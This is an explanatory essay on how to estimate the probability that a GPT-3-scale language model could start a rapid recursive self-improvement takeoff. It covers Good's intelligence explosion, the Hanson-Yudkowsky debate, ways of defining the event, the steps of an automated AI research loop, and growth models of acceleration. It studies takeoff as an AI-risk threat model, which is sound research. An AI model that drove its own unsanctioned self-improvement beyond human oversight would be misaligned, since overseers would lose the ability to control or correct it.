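# Estimating the probability that a GPT-3-scale language model could start a rapid self-improvement takeoff

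## GPT-3, takeoff and very small probabilities

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that continues text, which the American company OpenAI announced in May 2020. It was about ten times larger than any earlier model of its type, and it could do things nobody had specifically trained it to do, such as adding three-digit numbers after seeing a few worked examples. Its success renewed interest in the old idea that a machine good enough at designing machines could build a better successor, which could build a better one still, and that people might soon be unable to keep up. Writers on AI call the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI a takeoff. "Foom" is the informal word for a takeoff that lasts days to months and is driven by the AI's own improvements.

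Even a worried person is likely to assign a small probability to a model of GPT-3's size starting a rapid self-improvement takeoff. But small probabilities can differ greatly. One in ten thousand and one in a billion both sound like "no", yet the first is a hundred thousand times the second.

GPT-3 is long out of date. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that by 2026 developers were using AI to help write the code of new AI systems and to run experiments that improve them, and that leading companies were talking about giving AI more and more of the work of designing its successor.

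### What GPT-3 was

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3, a model with the single task of predicting the next token in a text. A token is a word or a piece of a word, on average about 0.7 of a word. To write a paragraph, the program picks a token according to its prediction, adds it to the text and predicts again. A network computes each prediction using 175 billion parameters, which are numbers that start out random and are adjusted in training. During training, the program predicts each next token in a passage of real text, and an algorithm nudges every parameter in the direction that would have made the true token more probable. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. Filtered web pages supplied 60 per cent of the mix, and the rest came from a more selective collection of web text, two collections of books, and English Wikipedia.

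GPT-3 can retain little of what it processes, which matters for any estimate of self-improvement. Its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, is 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,400 words. Its weights stay fixed after training. A user can put ten to a hundred worked examples into the prompt, and the answers often get better, but the effect is lost once the examples leave the window. Engineers can change the weights by training the model further on a particular task (fine-tuning), which Brown and colleagues thought promising but left for later work. When they found that a bug had left some of the test material in the training data, they judged it too expensive to retrain the model from scratch.

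The size of that expense follows from two numbers. For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training also needs a backward pass, the calculation of how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much as the prediction itself. Together that makes six operations per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens
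= 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹)
≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations

The paper gives a figure of 3.14 × 10²³ because Brown and colleagues start from a more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters. Both figures leave out the attention step, which relates tokens to one another and typically accounts for less than a tenth of the total. A machine that performed 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about ten years to train the model. OpenAI spread the work over a cluster of graphics processors that Microsoft provided. Running the finished model takes far less computation, at two operations per parameter for each token, or 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations per token. "GPT-3-scale" means a model with about 175 billion parameters, trained with about 3 × 10²³ operations.

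### The intelligence explosion

The idea of a runaway machine is decades old. In 1951, Alan Turing thought that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", as recorded in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments. The version that later writers quote is from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human being at all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", though he also wrote in the paper's first sentence that human survival "depends on the early construction" of such a machine.

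Ord points out that the process has to repeat, a step Good left implicit. The first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each must be better than the last at building AI. This is usually called recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term broadly, to include loops in which people still do almost all of the work and loops in which the gains soon taper off.

Good's argument assumes a machine that already surpasses every human at every intellectual task. He does not show that a weaker machine could reach that level on its own. He says an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he does not address its speed, and each round of improvement might bring a smaller gain than the last or take longer to complete. The argument does not apply to GPT-3 until someone shows that GPT-3 could do a useful part of the work of designing a better machine.

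Vernor Vinge quoted Good's passage in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* and tied it to the word "singularity", which the mathematician John von Neumann had used earlier for accelerating progress in general. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essential part of the singularity. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about how fast it would arrive. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts.

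Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools in secret until it can dominate most industries. He wrote that tools that aid one another are nothing new, and that the bursts of improvement they produce usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three such bursts in human history had been large and lasting enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public its first mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. The team was about as good a candidate for UberTool as anyone could ask for, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that effective tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come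 from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought this comparison missed the main variable. He called it "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its further production, and used it to explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the term and did not see why AIs should build on earlier wins any more than human tool teams do. In a later recap, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes Hanson as expecting gradual change, like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with each technology making the next one easier over decades or centuries. Neither man had a working general AI as evidence, so they argued largely about which past episodes were relevantly similar.

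### Why GPT-3 revived the argument

GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, worked in much the same way but had only 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI made GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger, which led to what *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) called "surprising behavior". GPT-3 could pick up a task from an instruction or a few examples in the prompt, which GPT-2 mostly could not do.

The change is sharpest in arithmetic. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes and gave each of them sums in plain English, with worked examples. The second largest, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit addition and subtraction right only about half the time and every other kind of problem right less than 10 per cent of the time. The full GPT-3 scored 100 per cent on two-digit addition and 80.2 per cent on three-digit addition. The team searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit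 additions and found only 17, so GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers. In another test, the models had to remove stray symbols inserted between the letters of a word. GPT-3 managed this about 8 per cent of the time when given only an instruction, and about 67 per cent of the time with a hundred examples in the prompt. Brown and colleagues were unsure whether it was learning the task on the spot or recognising something similar from training.

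The GPT-3 paper drew little public attention at first. The essayist Gwern Branwen complained in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that it had "sunk almost without a trace", and noted that more people paid attention once OpenAI let some of the public try the model. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that workshop participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from a larger model and more data, and that several expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3.

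Branwen went further. The scaling hypothesis, which gives the essay its title, holds that intelligence comes from simple networks and simple learning rules at sufficient scale, without a specially invented mechanism for each mental faculty. If so, getting from GPT-3 to general intelligence might mostly take money, and not very much of it. Branwen estimated that GPT-3 cost around $5 million to train and thought a thousandfold increase worth attempting. The essay projects from OpenAI's published curve that a thousand times more compute would lower the cross-entropy loss, a measure of the model's error in predicting real text, from about 1.73 to about 1.24. Branwen wrote "I don't know" about what new abilities such a drop would bring. In the introduction, Branwen wondered whether the 2020s would bring "sigmoid or singularity", meaning a curve that levels off or one that does not.

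This was a good reason to revise one's views about larger models. It is much weaker evidence about takeoff from GPT-3 itself, because people made the networks bigger in all of these results, and none shows GPT-3 improving a network. Brown and colleagues also report that GPT-3's longer texts lost coherence and contradicted themselves, that it had trouble with questions like whether cheese melts in a fridge, and that it did little better than chance at some tasks that involve comparing two sentences. The jump in arithmetic is still a worry, because this skill improved suddenly while prediction error fell smoothly with scale, and people still dispute whether more dangerous skills could arrive as suddenly.

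### Odds, log-odds and orders of magnitude

A probability is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). If a bag holds one red ball and four white ones, the probability of drawing the red ball at random is 1/5, or 0.2. Odds are the probability p that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, p/(1 − p). The odds of drawing the red ball are 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. GPT-3 has about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, so it is about two orders of magnitude larger. One in ten thousand and one in a billion are five orders of magnitude apart.

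Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base ten, odds of 1 to 10 give log-odds of −1, and even odds give 0.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 1 in 11 | 1 to 10 | −1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 9,999 | about −4 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 to 999,999,999 | about −9 |

On the ordinary probability scale, the step from 50 to 51 per cent is about a hundred times as large as the distance between the last two rows. In log-odds, the step is about 0.02 and the distance is 5. Log-odds are better for thinking about evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, multiplies the odds by how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In log-odds, this multiplication becomes addition. Suppose, for illustration, that somebody observes GPT-3 doing something a hundred times more probable if it can start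 a takeoff than if it cannot. The observation adds 2 to their log-odds. A person at −4 moves to −2, a probability of about 1 per cent, which is quite alarming. A person at −9 moves to −7, or one in ten million, and can go on much as before. Both have responded correctly to the evidence, and they are still five units apart.

A probability of exactly zero has log-odds of minus infinity, so no finite amount of evidence can change it. Good, a Bayesian, applied this to his own beliefs. According to Gizmodo, he disbelieved in God but gave God's existence a small positive probability so that he could learn from any new data.

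### What the difference is worth

The usual way to weigh an unlikely disaster is to multiply its probability by the loss. If a takeoff killed all eight billion people, the expected loss would be 800,000 lives at a probability of one in ten thousand and eight lives at one in a billion. At a million dollars per life, the smaller loss is $8 million, which is not far from Branwen's figure for training the model and would justify at most a few million dollars of precautions. The larger loss is $800 billion, and to justify training the model despite it, a developer would need either enormous benefits or a very good reason to lower the probability estimate. All of these inputs are invented, but the ratio between the two results depends only on the two probabilities.

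The gap can matter more over many training runs. If each of a thousand runs had an independent one in ten thousand chance of starting a takeoff, the chance of at least one takeoff would be about 9.5 per cent. At one in a billion per run, it would be one in a million. Independence is a generous assumption, since models of the same kind mostly share the same limits, and if one cannot improve itself, the next probably cannot either.

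If the stakes are large enough, any probability above zero can also seem to demand action. Someone who counts a thousand times as many future lives gets an expected loss of 8,000 lives even at a probability of one in a billion. Hanson saw the same problem with UberTool. The possible gains were so large that even a tiny chance of success might tempt an investor, so he asked what it would take to convince anyone that the company had even that chance. Anyone who estimates one in ten thousand for GPT-3 has to answer the same question. Anyone who estimates one in a billion has to defend that number too, because it implies near-certainty about a kind of system that surprised many of the people who study it, and people's calibration (how often they turn out to be right at the confidence they state) is hard to check for probabilities this close to zero.

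## Stating the event so that it can have a probability

"GPT-3 could foom" is too vague to have a probability. "GPT-3" might mean the network OpenAI trained in 2020, anything people could build with the same amount of computation, or GPT-3's larger descendants. The claim also doesn't specify how fast the improvement has to be or when it has to start. Two people who interpret it differently will give different probabilities even if they have the same beliefs about the world.

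Surveys of AI researchers show how much the definition of the event can matter. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describe a 2023 survey in which the median respondent gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. For the full automation of labour, the median year was 2116. Automating labour also requires employers to adopt the machines, but 69 years is a long time to allow for that, and Sarma and colleagues count the gap among the effects of wording. They don't attribute all disagreement to definitions, because people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. Agreeing on the event will therefore show who actually disagrees about GPT-3, but it will not settle those disagreements.

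### Four events under one name

"A GPT-3-scale language model starts a takeoff" could describe at least four events. In reading A, the 2020 model itself takes off, either during training or when people use it afterwards. In reading B, it takes off inside added software that gives it a memory and tools and calls it repeatedly on the same job. In reading C, the model that takes off is a new one, trained with about as much compute as GPT-3 (3 × 10²³ operations) but with later algorithms that get more out of each operation. In reading D, it is a much larger successor with the same type of design as GPT-3.

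Nobody runs a bare network without the small program that picks its tokens, so it seems fair to let A include that program and a person typing prompts. B includes software that stores text outside the 2,048-token window, runs the model's output as code, or calls the model without a person.

Reading D has to specify a size, because ten times GPT-3's compute and the thousandfold increase that Branwen thought worth attempting are different events. With no limit on size, D is close to the question of whether this kind of AI can ever take off.

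If the bare model can take off, so can the model with added software, since the software might do nothing. A also implies C, as long as "later algorithms" includes old ones, because somebody could spend the same compute on training GPT-3 again. The step from A to D is less certain, because it relies on the experience that larger models of this type can usually do what smaller ones can. D doesn't imply C, because a takeoff might need more than 3 × 10²³ operations however good the algorithm is. Nor does C imply D, since GPT-3's design might lack something that no increase in size will supply.

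This pattern holds for what a system is able to do, but not always for what actually happens. If the bare model had taken off in June 2020, people might never have written the extra software, and A would have occurred without B. The easiest fix is to define B as a takeoff by the 2020 model with any added software or none. A's probability then cannot be higher than B's, which gives a quick check on any pair of estimates.

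Here is one set of beliefs that a single person could hold. The probabilities are invented.

| Reading | What takes off | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | The 2020 model itself | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| B | The 2020 model, with or without added software | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| C | A new model with GPT-3's training compute and later algorithms | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| D | A successor of the same design with a thousand times the compute | 1 in 10,000 |

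Two people can accept every probability in the table and still give answers five orders of magnitude apart, because they take the question to be about different events. An optimist who takes it to be about A will answer one in a billion, and a pessimist who takes it to be about D will answer one in ten thousand. Asking the pessimist about A would show whether they really disagree, which they do if the answer is still one in ten thousand.

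### How fast is rapid?

The simplest definitions classify a takeoff by how long it lasts. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, lists those in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. LessWrong's *AI takeoff*, an entry on a discussion site where much of this debate takes place, applies the word "FOOM" to a rise that takes minutes, days or months, so it would include a three-month takeoff that Bostrom would call moderate. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* quotes Yudkowsky's own phrase from 2008, "a fast, local increase in capability", which doesn't specify a duration. "Local" means that one project pulls away from the rest of the world.

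Bostrom measures the speed of a takeoff from roughly human-level AI, so his definition leaves out the time GPT-3 would need to get there. If GPT-3 took fifty years to reach human level and its successor then far surpassed people in a day, that would count as a fast takeoff. Anyone worried about GPT-3 in 2020 presumably had something quicker in mind.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano defines takeoff speed by economic growth rather than elapsed time. In his slow takeoff, as AI Impacts quotes it, world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He also expects an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. In a fast takeoff, output doubles within one year before any four-year doubling is complete. The two intervals must not overlap. Otherwise every takeoff would count as slow, because output that doubles in one year has also doubled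 over any four years that include it.

"Slow" is relative here. At 3 per cent annual growth, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires about 19 per cent annual growth, which would be extraordinary by historical standards, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent.

Economic output can also jump without a jump in the technology. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes this point by dividing the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. For example, suppose total output is 1,000, of which AI supplies 2, and the AI part grows tenfold every year while the rest grows by 3 per cent. Output is about 1,048 after one year, 1,259 after two and 3,091 after three. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, because output more than doubles in the third year and no four-year doubling came first. Yet the AI part grew at the same rate throughout, and was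 at first too small to notice in the total.

Conversely, an AI could become far more capable than people with nothing unusual in the output figures. Sarma and colleagues point out that Bostrom's and Christiano's definitions give different answers if AI improves quickly inside a laboratory before anyone deploys it. After American factories began to adopt electricity, the productivity gain took two to four decades to appear across manufacturing as a whole. Software spreads faster than electric motors, but output could still lag behind what an AI can do.

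We can also measure a takeoff by the work AI can do. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson measures the time from AI that could readily do 20 per cent of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to AI that could do all of them. Assuming human-level AI arrives by 2100, he gives about a 25 per cent chance that this takes less than a year. When he counts only the tasks in AI research and development, the chance drops to about 10 per cent. Both estimates come from the same forecast, but the choice of tasks changes when the takeoff starts and ends. He expects AI to automate AI research earlier than the rest of the economy, so by the time it can do a fifth of all cognitive work, it can already do more than a fifth of the research, and progress is faster from then on.

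For GPT-3, the event is best defined by combining a capability threshold with a limit in calendar time. The time limit should start when the model first improves an AI system, so that fifty years of slow improvement doesn't count as a takeoff. Economic output is a poor test for this event because a takeoff lasting a few months could be over before anybody published the figures.

### By when, and judged from when

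The event needs a second time limit, on when the takeoff starts, because a takeoff that is quick once it starts can still take a very long time to start. Without this limit, the probability can be much higher. Suppose engineers spend a few years preparing GPT-3 for the job and then leave it with a computer that never breaks down and performs 10²⁵ operations a second. In a billion years it would perform about 3 × 10⁴¹ operations, a billion billion times as many as the original training run. A person could think it quite likely that trial and error on this scale would eventually produce a better system, and that later improvements would come sooner, without thinking that the world was in any danger in 2020.

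The probability also needs its own date, because the evidence has changed since 2020. No takeoff from GPT-3 has come to light, so anyone asking today whether reading A happened can be far more confident that it did not than anyone could have been in 2020. It could still have happened without anyone noticing. If someone gave A one chance in ten thousand in 2020, and a takeoff had a 1 per cent chance of staying hidden until now, then the absence of any sign is about a hundred times less probable if the takeoff happened than if it did not. That person's log-odds fall from −4 to −6, or about one in a million.

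The original estimate of one in ten thousand can still be correct, because it was an estimate of the risk OpenAI ran when it trained and released the model, given the evidence people had at the time. A man who drives home drunk and arrives safely has still taken a risk, and his passengers can reasonably ask how large it was. The 2020 estimate is relevant to judging whether training GPT-3 was reckless, while the updated one is relevant to whether a hidden takeoff is under way now.

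The absence of a takeoff favours the optimist over the pessimist only very slightly. The optimist, who put the chance of takeoff at one in a billion, gave "no takeoff" a probability of 99.9999999 per cent. The pessimist, at one in ten thousand, gave it 99.99 per cent. The outcome therefore favours the optimist by a factor of about 1.0001. It favours both of them by a factor of about two over someone who had put the chance of takeoff at 50 per cent. Because a single outcome can't settle a disagreement between two such small estimates, the argument has to be about how GPT-3 worked and what it could do.

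Training raises a small difficulty, because anyone who read the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 already knew that the training run had ended without a takeoff. To judge training and use together, one has to treat the paper's account of the design and test scores as a description of what such a run produces, and ignore the known outcome of this one. Later experiments can still show that a 2020 estimate rested on a wrong idea of how these models work, but they were not part of the evidence available at the time.

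### A checklist and a working version of A

A probability for "GPT-3 could foom" is hard to interpret until its owner has answered these questions:

- Which system takes off: the 2020 model, the same model with added software, a new model with the same compute, or a larger successor (and how large)?
- How much of the work may people do?
- What starts the clock, and what level of ability stops it?
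- How long may the takeoff last?
- By what date must it begin?
- What evidence may the person judging it use, and does that include knowing how things turned out?

Defining an event precisely can change its forecast. Sarma and colleagues note that prediction platforms have to write criteria that somebody can check, and that these tend to make general AI a narrower and easier target, which probably pulls the forecast dates forward. For GPT-3, precision has the opposite effect. Every extra condition rules out some takeoffs that a worried person would care about, such as one that lasts thirteen months, so the probability can only stay the same or fall. A tiny probability for the version below therefore doesn't imply a tiny probability for reading D.

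The time limits in this version are choices, and other reasonable choices exist:

> Between the start of GPT-3's training and the end of 2021, the 175-billion-parameter model OpenAI announced in May 2020 begins a chain of improvements to itself or to successor systems. It starts with no added software except the program that picks its tokens. People may type prompts and carry out its suggestions, but AI systems do most of the work of finding and designing each improvement. Within twelve months of the first improvement, the chain produces a system that substantially outperforms people in virtually every cognitive domain. The probability is what a well-informed person would estimate from the evidence public at the end of May 2020, ignoring the fact that no takeoff had happened.

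## What a self-improvement loop requires, and what GPT-3 lacked

The working version of reading A requires a chain of improvements in which AI systems do most of the finding and designing. For each improvement, a person or program has to propose a change to the model or its training, code it, run a test, decide whether the result is a real gain or luck, and train the successor, which then starts the next round.

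*Will GPT-5 be able to self-improve?*, a forum post from when GPT-4 was new, describes how an AI company might automate all this. The company would prompt the model with every relevant paper and published program, asking first for a summary and then for code. A surrounding program would check that the code ran and return any errors to the model for debugging. Code that ran would be used to train toy models, and changes that helped there would be tried on medium and then large ones. The writer guessed that about one suggestion in a thousand would be any good, and was about 95 per cent confident that the plan would work with GPT-5 for at least a few rounds, but was unsure whether the gains would then speed up or taper off. The post was not written about GPT-3, but the steps it describes show where GPT-3 would have failed.

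### One trip round the loop

GPT-3 would have needed little compute to propose changes. A million proposals of 1,000 tokens each take 3.5 × 10²⁰ operations, about a thousandth of its training compute. The quality of those proposals is unknown, since the tests in the GPT-3 paper cover skills like arithmetic and language rather than research. The model's window of about 1,400 words is too short for most research papers, so people would have had to give it fragments. Still, the forum writer thought that recombining published ideas would be enough for the first few rounds, and GPT-3 was fairly good at recombining text.

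The evidence is much clearer on whether GPT-3 could turn a proposal into working code. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. They wrote the problems by hand because their models had trained on much of the public code on the web, which includes solutions to many published problems. The model has to write a short Python function from a description, and the function must pass a set of automatic checks called unit tests. GPT-3 solved 0 per cent of the problems, even though some were as easy as adding 1 to every number in a list.

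That score is out of date. In the same paper, a model called Codex solved 28.8 per cent of the problems with one attempt at each. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models generally beat people at optimisation problems in AI research, even when the people had between 8 and 40 hours.

The score of zero is also approximate. Chen and colleagues plot the score of a GPT model with 12 billion parameters, about a fifteenth of GPT-3's size, and elsewhere they describe the GPT models' scores as near 0 per cent. They had also seen GPT-3 write simple programs, which is partly why they built Codex, so the full model might have solved a few of the problems. But a useful change to a training system is much harder to write than a function that adds 1 to each number in a list. The forum writer found that even GPT-4 succeeded about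 95 per cent of the time on common beginners' problems and about 5 per cent of the time on new and difficult ones.

The HumanEval result appeared in July 2021, more than a year too late to count as evidence in the working version of A. The paper also shows that people made the improvements. Codex has the same type of design as GPT-3, and people collected 159 gigabytes of Python code for it, chose the training method and started the run.

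The next step is testing the code, which people would have to run on GPT-3's behalf. The compute needed depends on the size of the test. By the formula used earlier for GPT-3, training a toy network of 100,000 parameters on 2 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹² operations, so a million such tests would use a negligible fraction of GPT-3's training compute. Training a network of a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, and a thousand of those tests would use more than a third of GPT-3's training compute.

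Tests that take little compute help only if their results are right. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that when good suggestions are rare, even a slightly unreliable test will mostly pass bad ones. Suppose a million suggestions include 1,000 good ones, and the test passes 90 per cent of the good ones and 1 per cent of the bad ones. Then 900 good suggestions and 9,990 bad ones pass, so only about one in twelve is a real gain. If the errors are pure chance, retesting the suggestions that passed raises the share of real gains to about 89 per cent. But retesting doesn't filter out changes that improve toy models and fail in large ones.

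Good ideas can also fail small tests. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that much of the past gain in efficiency came from a few changes that matter more at larger scale. The forum writer expected to find strong improvements that would be obvious at 100,000 parameters and still hold at 10 billion. But he or she granted that self-improvement probably wouldn't take off if the gains were visible only in a full-size run.

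GPT-3 would have been poor at picking out the best of its own suggestions. Chen and colleagues had an improved version of Codex write 100 programs for each HumanEval problem. They got a correct program for 77.5 per cent of the problems when they used the unit tests to choose among the programs, but for only 44.5 per cent when they chose the one to which the model gave the highest average probability.

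Training a successor of the same size would have cost about as much as training GPT-3. OpenAI had already found it too expensive to retrain GPT-3 to fix a known bug, so it would have needed strong evidence before paying for a new training run on GPT-3's recommendation.

Ord shows that the time one trip round the loop takes, which he calls the generation time, also limits how explosive the growth can be. If a trip takes three months, only four fit into the twelve months in the working version, and each would have to multiply efficiency by 5.6 to produce a thousandfold gain. With monthly trips, each would have to multiply it by 1.8. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, with the whole field at work. Trips can be quicker if they change only a prompt or the software around the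 model, but the gains then have to come from the same fixed network.

An AI system has since completed the self-improvement loop at least once, with people's help. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent built on language models. It found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1 per cent.

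### When progress accelerates

Whether small gains like this add up to a takeoff depends on two opposing effects. Better software can do more research, but each further improvement is harder to find. Economists put both into a growth equation that goes back to work by Charles Jones in 1995. Let S be the level of the software, for example how much useful work a given computer can do with it. H is the research that people do and A is the research that AI does. The growth rate of S, in per cent per year, is then proportional to

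S^(−β) × (H + A)^λ

The exponent β is positive because researchers find the easy ideas first. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. The equation treats hardware as fixed, which is reasonable for a fast takeoff. As *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out, a company can deploy better software almost at once, while new chips and data centres take years.

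Now raise S by 1 per cent and leave the human staff as it is. The first factor falls by about β per cent. AI research rises by some percentage, which we can call ε. If AI does a fraction f of all research, total research rises by f × ε per cent, and the second factor rises by about λ × f × ε per cent. Growth speeds up if the rise is larger than the fall:

λ × f × ε > β

Dividing by β and writing r for λ/β gives

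r × f × ε > 1

The left-hand side is the loop gain. Progress accelerates if the gain is above 1, and slows down if it is below 1 unless people add more research. If AI did all the research (f = 1), and doubling its efficiency let the same computers run twice as many copies (ε = 1), acceleration would need only r > 1. Ord uses r for 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point as the r used here.

GPT-3 was nowhere near that case. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did none of the leading companies' research before 2025, and call this "very defensible" for 2023 and earlier. An f of 0.001, or one part in a thousand, is therefore generous to GPT-3. With r = 1.5, the condition becomes

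1.5 × 0.001 × ε > 1, so ε > 667

A 1 per cent improvement in the software would have to multiply the amount of research the AI does by about 760. This jump would need to happen only once, because AI would then be doing about 43 per cent of all research, and an ε of about 1.5 would be enough from there. But the jump would have to come just above GPT-3's level in 2020, and only a very sharp threshold could produce it. Some people expect abilities to arrive suddenly, but the equation gives no reason to expect a threshold at that point.

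Without a threshold, progress takes a long time to start accelerating. If λ = 1, β = 2/3 and ε = 1, and a fixed staff at first triples efficiency every year, progress doesn't accelerate until AI does two-thirds of the research. Reaching that share from one-thousandth takes about 130 years. Hiring more researchers would shorten the wait, but then people would be doing most of the work.

The equation is kind to GPT-3 in another way. It adds AI research to human research, as if enough of one could always replace the other. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that on this assumption some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, research consists of many tasks that depend on one another, and AI can do only some of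 them at all. If it can do a share α of the tasks, then even unlimited free copies can multiply total research by no more than

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for too little on another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for σ and an α of one in a thousand, the limit is about 1.0026. A limitless supply of GPT-3s would raise research output by about a quarter of 1 per cent. At α = 0.5, the limit is nearly sixfold.

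### Estimates of r

The ratio r is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort, and most people estimate it that way. Cunningham and colleagues take both as roughly tripling every year, which gives an r of 1. Tadepalli measures efficiency by how fast the computation needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen. Combining four estimates gives an efficiency gain by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while staff numbers at the leading companies have grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. On a logarithmic scale these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives an r of 1.07.

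Other estimates come from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, from Davidson and Houlden, and from Erdil and colleagues. Tadepalli compares them:

| Source | Kind of software | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Language models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
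| Forethought | AI software | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |

The ranges are wide because the data are poor. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of efficiency growth from 1.5 times a year, for the early training of small models, to 10 times a year, for the whole development process. If research effort triples every year, the lower rate gives an r of about 0.4 and the higher rate an r of about 2.1. Ho and Whitfill think the debate rests on less reliable data than most people realise, and that experiments would be the best way to improve it. Epoch AI adds that much of what researchers count as better algorithms may be better training data.

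For GPT-3, the uncertainty about r makes little difference. If f is one part in a thousand, ε must exceed 250 when r is 4 and 2,500 when r is 0.4. Across the published range of r, the required ε varies by one order of magnitude, while the optimist and the pessimist are five orders of magnitude apart. They must disagree about something other than r, most likely f or a threshold.

Once AI does a large part of the research, r matters a great deal. Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times and found self-sustaining acceleration in 49 per cent of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this share as a probability, because the input ranges come from noisy historical data. The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves, with acceleration in none of the draws in the slowest fifth and 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

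Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much AI would have to help with research today to sustain the loop. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points. With r at 1, that gain has to produce 1 per cent more research, so each full point must add about 15 per cent. They estimate that each point has added about 9 per cent since early 2025, based on a survey in which engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported working four times as fast with AI. That makes the loop gain a little under 0.6. The survey answers are probably too high, and faster engineering is only part of research. But 9 per cent is an average over a period in which the help was increasing, so each point may add more with the latest models.

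### Whether research runs out of computers

The growth equation leaves out the hardware that researchers need for experiments. If every new idea requires a large test run, a million extra AI researchers will soon be waiting for the same hardware. The shortage matters less if better thinking can replace some of the runs.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, the scarce input limits output. Whitfill and Wu consider an AI that can fully replace human researchers, on fixed hardware. With an elasticity above 1, explosive growth requires r > 1, as before. With an elasticity below 1, it requires a negative β, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. In that case a fixed human staff could produce an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

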